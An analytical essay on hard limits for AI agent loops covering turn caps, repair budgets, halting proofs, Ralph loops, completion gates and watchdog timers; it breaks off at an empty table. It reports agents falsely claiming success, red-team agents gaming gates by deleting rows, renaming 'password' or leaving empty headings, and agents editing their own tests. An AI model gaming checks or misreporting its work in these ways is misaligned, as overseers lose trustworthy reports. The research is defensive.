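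Qin Liu's *λ_A* (2026) takes a looser approach. It describes agents in a small formal language in which an agent may call itself only with a counter one lower than its own. Liu used Coq, a program that checks proofs, to prove that a loop with a cap of *n* ends within *n* passes, even if the model never signals that it is done. The proof assumes that every model call and tool call ends and that each pass calls the loop again at most once. The second assumption matters for subagents. If each pass started two copies of the loop, a job with a counter of 20 would still end, but it could take as many as 1,048,575 passes. This is another reason to make all the agents in a job share one total.

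Liu multiplies the cap by the cost of a call to get a maximum price, so 20 steps at $0.01 each cost at most $0.20. This limit holds only if $0.01 is the price of the most expensive call, which in an agent loop is often the last one because the context grows as the loop runs.

A limit on context addresses this. In the earlier run, which starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 500 per turn, the model reads about 12 million tokens over 200 turns. If the scaffold keeps the context to 30,000 tokens, the model reads at most 5.6 million. With the limit, the total grows in proportion to the number of turns instead of roughly with its square. However, the scaffold has to drop or summarize older material, so the agent may lose something it needs.

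Bounded-execution rules are harder to check for agents than for safety-critical software. A tool can confirm a flight program's loop bounds from its code, but an agent's limits may be spread across several places. Liu estimates that 46% of the agent configurations in use split their settings between a configuration file and separate Python code. Someone who reads only the file can't tell whether "an effective bound covers its feedback path", as *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) puts it.

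### Why a counted loop must end

Bhardwaj and colleagues build their proofs from a unit with three parts: a worker that does the task, a gate and a budget. A gate is a check on the finished work that the agent cannot alter and that decides whether the task is done. In outline, the unit works like this:

```
attempts = 0
while attempts < m:
    attempts = attempts + 1
    run the worker
    if the gate accepts the work: return DONE
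return HALT
```

The proof that the program ends is short. The counter starts at zero and rises by one on every pass, and no line lowers it, so after *m* passes the test at the top fails and the program returns `HALT`. An attempt is one run of the worker followed by one run of the gate, but it can contain a whole agent loop of many turns, which needs its own cap.

The proof requires only that the worker eventually returns, so the limit of *m* attempts holds whether the model is brilliant, broken or trying to keep itself running. This is the main attraction of putting the limit outside the model. Developers have to repeat tests of a model's behavior whenever they change the model, but the proof about the counter still holds.

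The argument also proves very little. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) applies it to a loop that revises a draft after each round of criticism, and the result holds even if an adversary writes the drafts. An earlier version of the theory made a stronger claim, called contraction, that successive drafts would move steadily closer together. The paper drops that claim and guarantees "termination, not contraction". It relies on measurement to determine whether the drafts settle down.

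Proving that a loop will end takes one more condition with a budget than with a counter. *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents* (2026) proves that a loop ends if every pass uses at least some fixed minimum of its budget. With $1 and a minimum charge of one cent, the loop can make at most 100 passes. Without a minimum, a loop whose passes cost 50 cents, then 25, then 12.5 and so on would never exhaust the dollar. A token budget always meets the condition because every pass uses at least one token.

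The program by Bhardwaj and colleagues also stops early if *w* attempts in a row make no progress, as measured by the gate's evidence. If the last progress came at attempt *j*, the run ends by attempt *j* + *w* or attempt *m*, whichever comes first. With *m* = 10 and *w* = 3, a worker that stalls after its second attempt stops at the fifth, which saves five attempts. A bad measure of progress, such as a timestamp that changes every time, makes this rule useless but cannot extend the run past attempt *m*.

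They checked these predictions with a scripted worker that repaired a set number of faulty records per attempt. The observed number of attempts matched the prediction in all nine tests of the cap and all four tests of the no-progress rule. The tests confirm that the program counts correctly, but they did not measure how often a real agent stalls.

### When a failed step can send work back

A larger job has several steps, such as designing, writing and testing a program. If testing fails because the design was wrong, it makes sense to go back to the design. In the system that Bhardwaj and colleagues describe, a step that has used up its attempts can trigger a repair, which restarts an earlier step and every step that depends on it. The restarted steps get all their attempts back, since they could do nothing without them.

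This breaks the counter proof. It relied on a counter that only rises, and a repair sets the counter back to zero.

The obvious remedy is to give each step its own limit on repairs. Suppose steps P and Q can each restart the other, and each may do so twice:

1. P fails and restarts Q. P has one restart left.
2. The restart gives Q a fresh set of budgets, including two restarts.
3. Q fails and restarts P, which gives P its two restarts back.
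4. P fails and restarts Q again.

The job can go on like this forever without either step exceeding its limit, because a restart restores a step's right to restart others. If restarts never did this, separate limits would also end the job, though usually with a higher maximum.

Bhardwaj and colleagues instead set one repair limit, *R*, for the whole run, and nothing refills it. The job then consists of the first round and at most *R* repair rounds. In each round, a step can use no more than its own allowance of attempts, so

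```
total attempts ≤ (R + 1) × (sum of the attempts allowed to each step)
```

Suppose a job has three steps, limited to 4, 6 and 5 attempts, and *R* is 2. One round takes at most 15 attempts, so three rounds take at most 45. If no attempt can cost more than $0.80, the job costs at most $36. An operator can work this out from the configuration before anything runs.

The job reaches 45 attempts only if the first two steps succeed on their last permitted attempt every time, while the third keeps failing and sends the work back to the first. If the third step can send work back only to the second, each repair round takes at most 11 attempts, and the maximum falls to 37 attempts, or $29.60. Bhardwaj and colleagues prefer the looser formula because an operator can use it without tracing which steps would run again.

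For comparison, if the second and third steps each had two restarts of their own that nothing could refill, the job could take up to five rounds. In the two rounds that end with the second step failing, the third step never runs, so each takes at most 10 attempts. The other three take at most 15 each, so the whole job takes at most 65 attempts.

The $0.80 has to be a true maximum, which requires limits on turns and context. If each attempt is an agent loop capped at 30 turns, the 45 attempts can take up to 1,350 turns.

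To prove the formula, Bhardwaj and colleagues track two numbers, the repairs left and the attempts left in the current round. They order pairs of these numbers the way a dictionary orders words, comparing the first number and using the second only to break ties. The example starts at (2, 15), and each attempt lowers the second number. A repair raises the second number but lowers the first, so a move from (2, 0) to (1, 15) is still a decrease. Pairs of whole numbers can't keep decreasing forever in this order, so the job must end. Adding the two numbers would not work, because the same repair would raise the sum from 2 to 16.

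The pair is the decreasing quantity that a termination argument requires, and keeping it decreasing in real software takes some care. The released program counts repairs from a log on disk because a count in memory would reset to zero after a crash. When the developers removed this safeguard to see whether a test would catch the change, the test never finished. The program also rejects any plan whose steps declare different values of *R*.

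Earlier research on workflows studied refills of this kind. An algorithm can still determine whether such a workflow stops, but none can determine in every case whether it always finishes properly. Bhardwaj and colleagues prove only that the job stops. They add the number because an operator who knows that a job will eventually stop still doesn't know what it will cost.

### The bound in Graph Harness

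Hu avoids the difficulty by ruling out repairs of this sort. The same paper that surveyed 70 agent projects proposes a design called Graph Harness, in which a planner lays out all the steps and their dependencies before execution starts. The plan contains no cycles and can't change while it is running. Each step has a time limit and a number of retries, and once a step has finished, nothing can reopen it. The total time is then at most

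```
sum over all steps of: time limit × (retries + 1)
```

plus a limit on each wait for a person's decision. With 3, 5 and 4 retries, which allow the same 4, 6 and 5 attempts as before, and ten minutes per attempt, the job takes at most 150 minutes.

Within a single round, Bhardwaj and colleagues use the same sum. They multiply it by *R* + 1 because finished steps can be reopened. At ten minutes per attempt, two repairs raise the maximum from two and a half hours to seven and a half.

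Hu also excludes recursion, where a step expands into further graphs during the run, because it makes execution harder to predict. If a plan turns out to be wrong, the system writes a new version. The theorem covers one version at a time, so an operator who wants a limit on the whole job also has to limit the number of versions.

The papers also handle human approval differently. Hu gives every wait a time limit. Bhardwaj and colleagues exclude runs that are waiting for a person from their theorem, so their guarantee covers the machine's work but not the job's total time.

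Graph Harness is a design with no implementation or experiments, so nobody knows how much useful work its restrictions would prevent. Hu recommends it for engineering tasks whose steps people can plan in advance, and considers the more flexible LangGraph better for exploratory work. This is a substantial concession because much of the work people give agents, such as finding the cause of a bug, is exploratory.

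### Halting and the alignment problem

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a more ambitious claim for hard limits in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They argue that AI systems should always halt because this makes it possible, in principle, to determine whether they are aligned. The article, published in *Scientific Reports*, expands a 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. It adds a discussion of agent frameworks and a formula for penalizing long runs, but the central proof is the same.

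They call a system aligned if all its outputs pass a judge, a program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. They assume that somebody has already written a judge that captures what people want. A question is decidable if some algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

The argument starts from a proof that no verifier can correctly determine, for every AI program, whether the program is aligned. If such a verifier existed, someone could write a program that runs the verifier on its own code and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. For example, if the verdict is "aligned", the program produces a misaligned output, which makes the verdict wrong.

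Alignment is decidable, however, for a program that always halts and takes inputs of a fixed length. If that length is *L* bits, there are 2^*L* possible inputs, so a checker can run the program on each one and pass every output to the judge. A single call to a language model is such a program because the surrounding software cuts the reply off at a maximum length. But nothing guarantees that an agent loop around the model will end. Melo and colleagues suggest restoring the guarantee with a global counter, which is a turn cap.

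No computer could come close to finishing the exhaustive check. A message of 100 characters, at eight bits per character, has 2^800 possible versions, or about 7 × 10^240. Melo and colleagues call the problem "decidable, though intractable". They suggest 2^80 checks as an example of a manageable limit, which would cover messages of only ten characters. An agent's input also includes every tool result. If each of 30 turns returns just 1,000 bits, the tool results alone have 2^30,000 possible combinations.

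A deeper difficulty, which the article partly acknowledges, is that every real computer has finite memory, so alignment is already decidable in principle for any program that runs on one, with or without a halting rule. Melo and colleagues reply that limits should be small enough to make checking practical. But exhaustively checking a bounded agent isn't practical either, so the halting rule doesn't solve the problem.

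*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives another reason to doubt that finiteness alone makes verification practical. It proves that no algorithm can certify the safe behavior of a highly capable general AI infallibly, completely and tractably, even when only finite hardware is considered. This is consistent with the check on 2^*L* inputs, because that check concerns one program with a fixed input size, while the proof covers finite machines of every size at once.

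Melo and colleagues also propose avoiding the exhaustive check by running the judge on each output as the system produces it and substituting a harmless output for any that the judge rejects. This method requires halting only because the judge can't examine an output that is never produced. Each model call in an agent loop already halts, so a scaffold could filter every action of an agent that runs forever. But it could not judge the run as a whole before the run ended, which matters if harmless-looking steps add up to harm.

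Their formula for penalizing long runs is a weaker substitute for the counter. It subtracts from the system's reward a penalty that grows with time until it exceeds any possible reward, so that stopping becomes the better choice. Unlike a counter in the scaffold, this works only if the system actually pursues the specified reward, which is what they set out to determine.

A system can do great harm before it halts. An agent capped at one turn can still delete a database in that turn. Melo and colleagues concede that halting does not guarantee alignment, and that someone could alter the outputs of any halting program to make it provably misaligned. Their argument makes hard limits relevant to the theory of verification, but it offers little help to an operator choosing a turn cap.

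### What the proofs take for granted

All the termination proofs assume that each model call and tool call ends. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that declaring a time limit did not ensure this in their own software. All 69 of their sample loops declared a limit, which the program displayed before each run and recorded afterward, but checked only between attempts. One loop with a 120-second limit spent more than 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default in another component stopped it.

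After correcting this, the developers found that the limits were wrong. Sixty-five of the loops allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, while a real agent took a median of 48 seconds for one. Nobody had noticed because nothing enforced the limits and the demonstration worker finished in under half a second. The developers recalculated the limits at 90 seconds per attempt, plus a reserve for winding down.

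A run can exceed even the corrected time limit. The program never cuts a gate off partway, because an unfinished check gives no verdict, and it lets the gate run for as long as the limit declared for the whole run. A run with a one-hour limit can therefore take two hours. Bhardwaj and colleagues disclose this, but an operator who reads only the configuration would miss it.

They recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If no test would fail, the limit has been declared but not shown to work.

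A loop can also stop without succeeding. One of their loops used up all its attempts and reported `HALT` on every run, as the theorem predicts, but the agent program it called had been returning nothing. `DONE` is more informative because it requires the gate's approval, but a gate can approve bad work.

### Replies from supporters of hard limits

The counter proof is trivial, as critics can fairly say, but its supporters regard that as a virtue, as JPL did when it asked for code that is "trivially correct". A limit that anyone can check in a minute is more useful to an operator than a subtle theorem about what a model will do. The proof doesn't stay trivial, however. As the mutual restarts of P and Q show, a design that gives every step its own sensible limit can still run forever, and it took a proof to make clear which limit must not refill.

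Another complaint is that worst-case figures are too loose to be useful, since most jobs with a $36 ceiling will cost much less. Bhardwaj and colleagues answer that a loose ceiling errs on the safe side because the run can't cost more than the operator approved. The ceiling is for deciding whether to authorize the job, and most of the savings in practice come from the no-progress rule. This reply is convincing for a single job but weaker for a company that must reserve the full $36 for each of several thousand jobs. A large *R* makes the problem worse because it multiplies the whole sum, which is why their program caps *R*.

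Supporters also don't need to claim that every run that ends is safe. A limit on a run's length restricts harm that builds up through repetition, such as spending, sending messages or overloading a server, but it doesn't prevent a single destructive command. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a promise of reliability.

A fixed limit will stop some runs that were about to succeed, and this is the hardest objection to answer. Supporters can reply that the operator may look at the unfinished work and authorize an extension. Each extension then has its own known maximum, and a person decides whether the next one is worth the money. The reply depends on that person, because if a script grants extensions automatically and without limit, the job can continue forever, for the same reason that P and Q can.

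## The case for letting the task decide when to stop

Nobody knows in advance how long it will take to find a bug, answer a research question or search a database. People who object to preset limits conclude that a run should end when evidence shows that the work is done. They want developers to focus on defining that evidence instead of choosing a limit.

### Why a preset number is arbitrary

Suppose every attempt at a task has the same chance *p* of succeeding, whatever happened before. The chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is then

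```
1 − (1 − p)^n
```

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 10%, ten attempts produce at least one success 65% of the time, and 22 attempts do so 90% of the time. If *p* is 2%, ten attempts produce a success only 18% of the time, and reaching 90% takes 114. An operator who doesn't know *p* has no basis for choosing between a limit of 22 attempts and a limit of 114, and usually nobody learns *p* until the agent has made many attempts.

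A fixed cap on attempts also applies regardless of what they achieve. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their loop with a cap of ten attempts and a scripted worker that repaired one faulty record per attempt. Given 12 faulty records, the worker made progress on every attempt, but the loop stopped after the tenth with two records left. Under the cap alone, a worker that repaired nothing would also have received ten attempts.

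Their no-progress rule can be used to distinguish between these workers. But it needs a visible sign of progress, and searching, unlike repair work, often doesn't produce one. A programmer can rule out ten possible causes of a bug without changing a file, and a search can find nothing until the last record. A rule that required changed files would stop both.

### The Ralph loop

The best-known design for letting an agent continue is the Ralph loop, which restarts an agent on the same objective again and again. Its creator, the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, named it after Ralph Wiggum of *The Simpsons* because it is "kind of dumb", "kind of lovable" and never gives up. The original is one line of shell script, which Dex (2026), in *A Brief History of Ralph*, reproduces:

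```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | npx --yes @sourcegraph/amp ; done
```

`while :` means "repeat forever". Each pass starts a coding agent called Amp and gives it the same file of instructions. The agent can see the code that earlier passes left behind but not their conversations.

The design is mainly meant to manage context. In *Inventing the Ralph Wiggum Loop*, Huntley says that a model given too many goals may drop one, so each pass should do only one thing. He concedes that the method is "incredibly inefficient" because every pass reloads the specifications. Dex, an early user, also thinks the point is to split work into small pieces with separate contexts, not to "run forever".

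Restarting can use fewer tokens than one long conversation. The earlier 200-turn run, whose context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 500 per turn, reads about 12 million tokens, counting cached text in full. Ten passes of 20 turns read about 3 million, or about 7 million if each pass has to load another 20,000 tokens of specifications and code.

The script doesn't check whether the objective has been met. Huntley relies on what he calls back pressure, meaning tests and other automatic checks that reject bad work. On his website, he says the technique "feeds errors back into simple prompts" until the software works. Later passes can fix what the checks reject, but a person still has to stop the script.

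Stopping too late also causes problems. Dex recounts Huntley's warning about "overbaking", in which a loop that runs too long adds things nobody requested, such as support for post-quantum cryptography. In August 2025 Dex spent about an hour, part of it with a colleague, preparing a document of coding standards, then set a Ralph loop to make a codebase comply. After six hours the agent claimed to be finished, and Dex stopped it. Colleagues mostly liked the result, but it soon conflicted with other changes to the code, and the team never merged it.

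In another experiment that went worse, Dex had one Ralph loop write specifications from a half-page description and a second loop build the program, without reading the specifications or the code. The specifications were far from what Dex wanted. Dex concluded that people who don't know what end state they want, or how to test for it, won't know what to do when the loop is done, and that the technique is usually wrong for exploratory work. This weakens the case for open-ended runs, since a preset limit is most arbitrary in exploratory work.

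Letting a loop run on can be cheap. Huntley puts the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a loop at $10.42 an hour. At that rate, a loop that somebody forgets for a week costs about $1,750, less than many engineers earn in that time. A system that starts hundreds of such loops would cost hundreds of times as much.

### Goals with a test attached

Willison describes Codex's goal mode as OpenAI's version of the Ralph loop. Unlike the Ralph shell script, it stops when the model marks the goal complete.

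OpenAI argues that a long run needs a clear finish more than supervision. It says a good goal is "bigger than one prompt but smaller than an open-ended ...", and that Codex should know what "done" means before it starts. In a migration, for example, the agent might be done when the new version passes its tests and the team can still go back to the old one. If the agent's status reports become vague, OpenAI recommends tightening the goal instead of adding instructions one at a time.

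OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* contrasts a weak goal with a strong one. "Implement the plan in this Markdown file" is weak because it provides nothing to test the result against. The strong goal is to port a library to another language, keep its public interface compatible and pass the original unit tests. OpenAI gives the example of porting Rich, a Python library for formatting terminal text, to Rust. The port was not ready until it passed Rich's original tests.

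That example is unusually favorable because the tests existed before the agent began. In another of OpenAI's sample goals, Codex is asked to implement a plan while "creating tests for each milestone", so it writes the checks on its own work. Even with existing tests, Codex itself judges whether it has reached the goal. If it can also edit the tests, they can't be relied on to keep it from stopping before the work is done.

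Claude Code has a similar command that lets a second model decide when to stop. After each turn, a small, fast model checks whether the user's condition holds, and if it doesn't, Claude starts another turn (as Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal* explains). The run also ends if the small model judges the condition impossible to satisfy. A hopeless task can therefore end without a turn cap, but only if the small model recognizes that it is hopeless.

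### Long runs in 2026

Several long runs in 2026 produced results that a low cap would have prevented. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a C compiler from scratch. The project took two weeks, nearly 2,000 sessions and $20,000, and produced 100,000 lines of code that can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three processor families. Willison reports in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026) that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

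Writing a compiler is well suited to stopping on evidence, because the compiler either builds the kernel or it doesn't. The choice of evidence still matters. Claude Opus 4.5, the predecessor of the model Carlini used, could write a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. If passing those suites had been the stopping condition, a run could have counted as a success while producing a compiler of little practical use.

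In August, Anthropic reported a run in which two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a target. Protein engineers have historically needed months per target. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that the designs worked and that some beat those of human experts. In one mode, the models could use up to 12,500 hours on Nvidia H100 processors over a 48-hour session, or about 260 processors running throughout. The models worked autonomously but had limits on both time and computing, so the run is better evidence for generous limits than for no limits.

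The third run had a large search space and a result that is harder to check. In September, Anthropic said about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense that biologists adapted for gene editing. If all the agents worked throughout, that is about 20,000 agent-hours. As of early October, nobody knew the system's function.

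The finding's novelty is disputed. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. In September, the New York Times reported Anthropic's statement that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team could not access them.

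The dispute shows that an agent with a goal such as "find something new" has no test it could run to decide when to stop. Software can check whether a DNA pattern is really in the databases, but not whether the pattern is new to science, because that depends partly on work that other people haven't published.

### What a larger budget buys

These cases show that long runs can succeed, but they are successes that a company chose to publish, so they don't show how often a bigger budget turns failure into success. The best evidence on that question is less encouraging, because accuracy leveled off at intermediate cost in the runs that Bai and colleagues compared.

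The formula for repeated attempts helps explain why. Suppose half of a company's tasks have a 10% chance of success per attempt and the agent can't solve the other half. With ten attempts per task, the agent solves 33% of the tasks. With 20 it solves 44%, and with 40 it solves 49%. The last 20 attempts add only five percentage points, and nearly all the money for them goes to tasks the agent can't solve.

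Stopping on evidence of completion avoids wasted attempts after a success, but it doesn't help with the unsolvable half. Those runs never produce that evidence, so they continue indefinitely unless something else stops them.

Carlini's project suggests that a better model can matter more than a longer run. Opus 4.5 could not produce a compiler that could handle large projects, but its successor, Opus 4.6, did. An operator who kept running the older model might have paid for many more attempts without succeeding.

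### Whether agents recognize finished work

An agent that stops on its own judgment has to notice when it has finished. *Done, But Not Sure* measures this separately from the ability to do the task. The researchers ran 20 models through 1,000 episodes in simulated houses, with tasks such as finding an object or switching on a lamp. The agents saw only first-person images and got no feedback messages on whether their actions had worked. They had to end each episode with a report, which software checked against the actual state of the house.

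This produced two scores. One counted episodes in which the house ended in the required state, and the other counted only those in which the agent also reported it correctly.

| Model | Required state reached | Reached and correctly reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.7% | 56.4% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 40.4% | 37.1% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 39.9% | 17.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.2% | 24.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.2% | 21.1% |

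Doubao and InternVL were almost equally good at the tasks, but their measured success differed by 19.7 percentage points. InternVL reached the required state in 399 episodes, but in 201 of these it used up its remaining steps without reporting. After reaching that state, it mostly kept moving around.

Some other models made the opposite mistake. GPT-5.4 filed a false report in 54.0% of episodes and Claude Sonnet 4 in 69.9%. For each of the ten models analyzed in detail, between 65% and 88% of false claims of success came when the agent had made no progress toward the goal.

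Gemini's small gap partly supports letting models decide when to stop, because when Gemini finished a task, it nearly always reported it. But it also filed false reports in 24.6% of episodes. At most 1.3 percentage points of those can be episodes where it reached the required state, so it must have filed false reports in at least 55% of the episodes it failed. An operator could not safely take Gemini's report of success as proof that the task was done.

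The researchers then gave the agents slightly more information after each action, telling them when an object was out of reach or something blocked their path. Gemini's rate of correctly reported success rose by 13 points. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 10.8 steps per episode instead of 6.8 and made far fewer false reports, but its success rate rose by only 0.9 points. Working longer mostly replaced its false reports with episodes that ended with no report.

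These results may overstate the problem for coding agents, which can run tests and read the output. The study covered only one simulator, and some of its models are well behind current ones. The required report may also have caused errors that a simple stop button would not. Still, the difference between Doubao and InternVL shows that an agent's skill at a task is a poor guide to whether it will stop at the right time.

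### How often gates accept bad work

The obvious remedy is to have a gate, not the agent, decide when to stop. This works only as well as the gate does. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured the gates in their catalogue of 69 loops for jobs in areas such as law, finance, medicine and software. They found 47 defects, although the gates had passed review and shipped.

The typical defect was a check that passes when the thing it is supposed to check is missing. One gate for bookkeeping required that debits equal credits and that every transaction have a category. Both conditions hold for an empty ledger, so an agent could pass by deleting every row. The agent's instructions forbade deleting rows, but the gate didn't check for deletions. Another gate was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it searched only for citations to publications on its reference list, so it never examined fabricated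 cases cited to any other publication.

Bhardwaj and colleagues describe all 47 defects as examples of this flaw, but their breakdown is more mixed. In 20 cases the gate accepted bad work, and in another 14 it still did so after a partial fix. In two cases it rejected good work. In the other 11 it correctly detected a problem but reported that it could not run the check, which stops the loop instead of having the agent try again.

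The researchers found some of these defects by asking five AI agents to cheat. Each agent saw a loop's purpose and a finished piece of work, but not the gate's code, and had to edit the work so that it met the letter of the requirement but defeated its intent. In a confidentiality agreement, one agent kept the required heading but canceled the obligation in the text beneath it. To get past a gate that checked code for passwords, an agent renamed `password` to `passwd`. In several loops, deleting the faulty item was enough. An agent that works until it passes a gate has an incentive to find the same shortcuts.

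After repairing the gates, the researchers tested them on 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work, and the gates accepted none. The gates also rejected none of 62 harmless edits, so they hadn't become too strict. But the researchers had used the same kinds of damage to guide the repairs, which made the test much easier to pass.

The researchers therefore left the gates unchanged and tried a new kind of damage. The earlier mechanical edits had wiped out whole files or replaced their contents with filler. The new edits kept the structure but removed the content, leaving, for example, headings with no text under them or functions that did nothing. The gates accepted 14 of these 60 edits, or 23.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 14.4% to 35.4%.

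The initial count was 21 of 67, but a review found that seven of the damaged items still met their requirements. For example, one requirement was that tests contain no fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed the waits. Three of the real failures were legal-document gates that accepted headings with nothing beneath them. The developers had already fixed this flaw in a gate for operating manuals but had not checked similar gates for it.

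The researchers created the defects themselves, so neither zero nor 23.3% is the rate at which a real agent would get bad work accepted. The comparison does show that a perfect score on familiar defects is weak evidence that gates will catch unfamiliar ones. The 23.3% comes from gates that had just been repaired with considerable effort by their developers, and ordinary test suites rarely get that much scrutiny.

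Imperfect gates are especially troublesome in a loop without a cap, because every failed attempt is another chance for bad work to slip through. Suppose each attempt has a chance *s* of producing good work, which the gate accepts, and a chance *f* of producing bad work that the gate accepts by mistake. If the loop continues until the gate accepts something, the share of runs that end with bad work is

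```
f / (s + f)
```

If a gate wrongly accepts only 1% of bad work and 5% of attempts are good, about 16% of runs end with bad work. If only 0.5% of attempts are good, the figure is 67%. If the task is impossible, every run that ends does so with bad work. A cap of ten attempts would reduce the chance of accepting bad work in that case to under 10%. These figures assume that attempts don't influence one another. An agent could do better if it learns from rejections, but would do worse if it learns to exploit the gate.

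### Why a gate still beats the agent's word

Defenders of this approach can accept all these measurements and still argue that a flawed gate is better than no gate. Without one, most agent loops rely on the agent's own report, and the household experiments show how unreliable that can be. Developers can also inspect a gate, test it on known defects and repair it, and any repair applies to every later run.

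Bhardwaj and colleagues tested their program with workers designed to cheat. Falsely declaring success had no effect, because the program never reads the worker's claims when deciding whether the job is done. Attempts to edit the gate or change which tests it ran also failed, because the program checks for tampering before it runs the gate. The only attack that the design alone couldn't stop was deleting the work, which succeeded wherever the gate didn't check that the work was still there.

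Not every requirement has an obvious test. The catalogue reduces "the prose is readable" to an average of at most 25 words per sentence, which a program can check but an unreadable text could easily satisfy. A model can judge such requirements more flexibly, at the risk that the agent's work will persuade it. Bhardwaj and colleagues show that the safe arrangement is to require approval from both a gate and a model. Because all work must still pass the gate, adding the model can't let through more bad work, although it can reject more good work. If approval from either one were enough, persuading the model would get around the gate.

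Their own experiments also produced a case that needed both a gate and a cap. They ran four loops with coding agents from four providers, allowing four attempts per loop. At first, one agent failed every loop while the others succeeded on their first attempt. The researchers found that their configuration had denied it permission to write files. When they asked it to create a file in the current folder, it put the file in a folder of its own and reported "Created and verified". In the original runs, the gate correctly rejected the unchanged work each time, so no false success entered the record. But the agent could never have satisfied the gate, and only the cap of four attempts ended the runs.

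## The case for limited work periods inside a service that keeps running

The agent that couldn't write files needed a gate to reject its work and a cap to end its attempts. A long job can have both if it is divided into work periods, each with a fixed budget. When a period's budget runs out, ordinary software checks for evidence that the period achieved something and grants another only if it finds some. This is a middle position between hard limits and open-ended runs, since the service that grants the limited periods can stay up for years.

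JPL's exception for server loops already permits this arrangement, because it lets a program wait for requests forever as long as the work on each request must finish. In outline, an agent service of this kind looks like this:

```
loop forever:
    job = wait for next job
    repeat at most 4 times:
        run the agent loop with a budget of $4
        if the gate accepts the work: report DONE and take the next job
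        if there is no new evidence of progress: leave the inner loop
    save the work and pass the job to a person
```

Codex's goal mode has a similar outer loop, but it adds a prompt to continue whether or not the last stretch of work accomplished anything. Under the middle view, the loop would check for progress before continuing. An assistant that handles email for months can work this way too. Each message is a job with its own limit, and saved notes carry over what the assistant needs to remember.

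### What a day of jobs can cost

Suppose a period costs at most $4 and a job gets one period plus three renewals. A job then costs at most 4 × $4 = $16. If the service accepts 25 jobs a day, one day's jobs cost at most 25 × $16 = $400.

Most days would cost less than the $400 maximum. Suppose 14 jobs finish in their first period, three finish in their second, six stall in their first and two use all four. Even if every period spends its full $4, the total is $136. If each job had a single $16 budget with no progress checks along the way, the six stalled jobs could spend $96 instead of $24, bringing the total to $208. The maximum is the same under both schemes because it depends only on the caps.

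The $4 ceiling has to be a true maximum, so a scaffold whose responses can cost up to $0.70 each must stop making new calls once it has spent $3.30, or earlier if several subagents share the budget. If a model performs the progress check, the budget has to cover that too.

The service must also enforce the limit of 25 jobs and count resubmitted failures toward it. Otherwise, a script could refill the budget by resubmitting every failure as a new job. The global repair limit prevents the same problem within a single run.

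The $400 covers the jobs accepted in a day, which can differ from that day's bill. If 25 jobs arrive just before midnight and 25 more the next morning, the second day's spending could reach $800. An operator who needs to limit spending per calendar day has to add a separate counter.

### How a watchdog timer works

A budget check runs only if the program reaches it, so a service also needs protection against a work period that hangs. Embedded systems use a watchdog timer for this. Each signal from the supervised software restarts the timer's countdown, and if the countdown reaches zero, the timer resets the processor. *Run Time Robustness*, a UNC Charlotte lecture, calls the signal a heartbeat and describes the reset as a crude last resort for getting software back to a known state.

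The supervised software should be able to restart the timer but have no other control over it. *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* (Ganssle, 2011) explains that if the timer and the processor share a clock and it fails, both stop. A crashed program also often keeps executing stray instructions, which could switch the timer off or change its settings. The timer should trigger a full reset instead of an interrupt, since an interrupt relies on the crashed processor to run more code. It also has to reset attached devices, because the faulty program may have left them in a bad state.

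A crashed program can be dangerous if it can still influence its watchdog. Ganssle saw this happen with a factory gauge that measured hot steel using a beam of gamma rays. Defective hardware crashed the gauge's software, and the watchdog correctly closed a lead shutter over the radiation source. An executive then put his head in the beam's path. The crashed program was still executing something, which caused the watchdog to reopen the shutter.

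An agent's watchdog should therefore run in a separate process, preferably on another machine, under an account the agent can't use. It needs to be able to stop the scaffold and anything the scaffold has started. If it stops only the scaffold, a rented server the agent launched could keep running and adding to the bill.

### Being alive and making progress

A basic watchdog shows only that something is still sending the signal. In a program with many tasks, the sender may be the only task still working. Ganssle advises against sending the signal from an interrupt routine, because these routines can keep running after the main program has crashed. A scaffold that sends heartbeats from a background thread has the same flaw, since the heartbeats continue even when the agent loop is stuck waiting for a tool.

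Better watchdogs require more evidence that the program is working. A windowed watchdog resets the system if the signal comes too early or too late, since a crashed program is unlikely to get the timing right by accident. For programs with several tasks, Ganssle recommends giving each task a counter that it increments whenever it runs. A separate watchdog task checks the counts at regular intervals. If it checks once a second, a task that starts every 50 milliseconds should have a count of about 20. If every count is between its minimum and maximum, the watchdog task signals the timer and resets the counts to zero. Otherwise it sends no signal, and the timer expires.

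The ordinary tasks in this design only report that they ran. They don't assess their own health, so a fault in one of them can't produce a false assessment of the whole system. For tasks that run at irregular intervals, Ganssle suggests running the full test suite for a day or a week, recording the highest and lowest counts, and adding a margin. An operator could do the same with records of successful agent runs to find the normal range of turns per hour.

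Even this watchdog checks only that the software runs with about the right timing. Ganssle points out that no watchdog can detect a program working on corrupt data unless the corruption visibly affects how the program runs. Agents have a similar problem on a larger scale, because an agent can complete turns at a normal rate without getting closer to finishing.

| Evidence | What it establishes | An agent that would still pass |
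|---|---|---|
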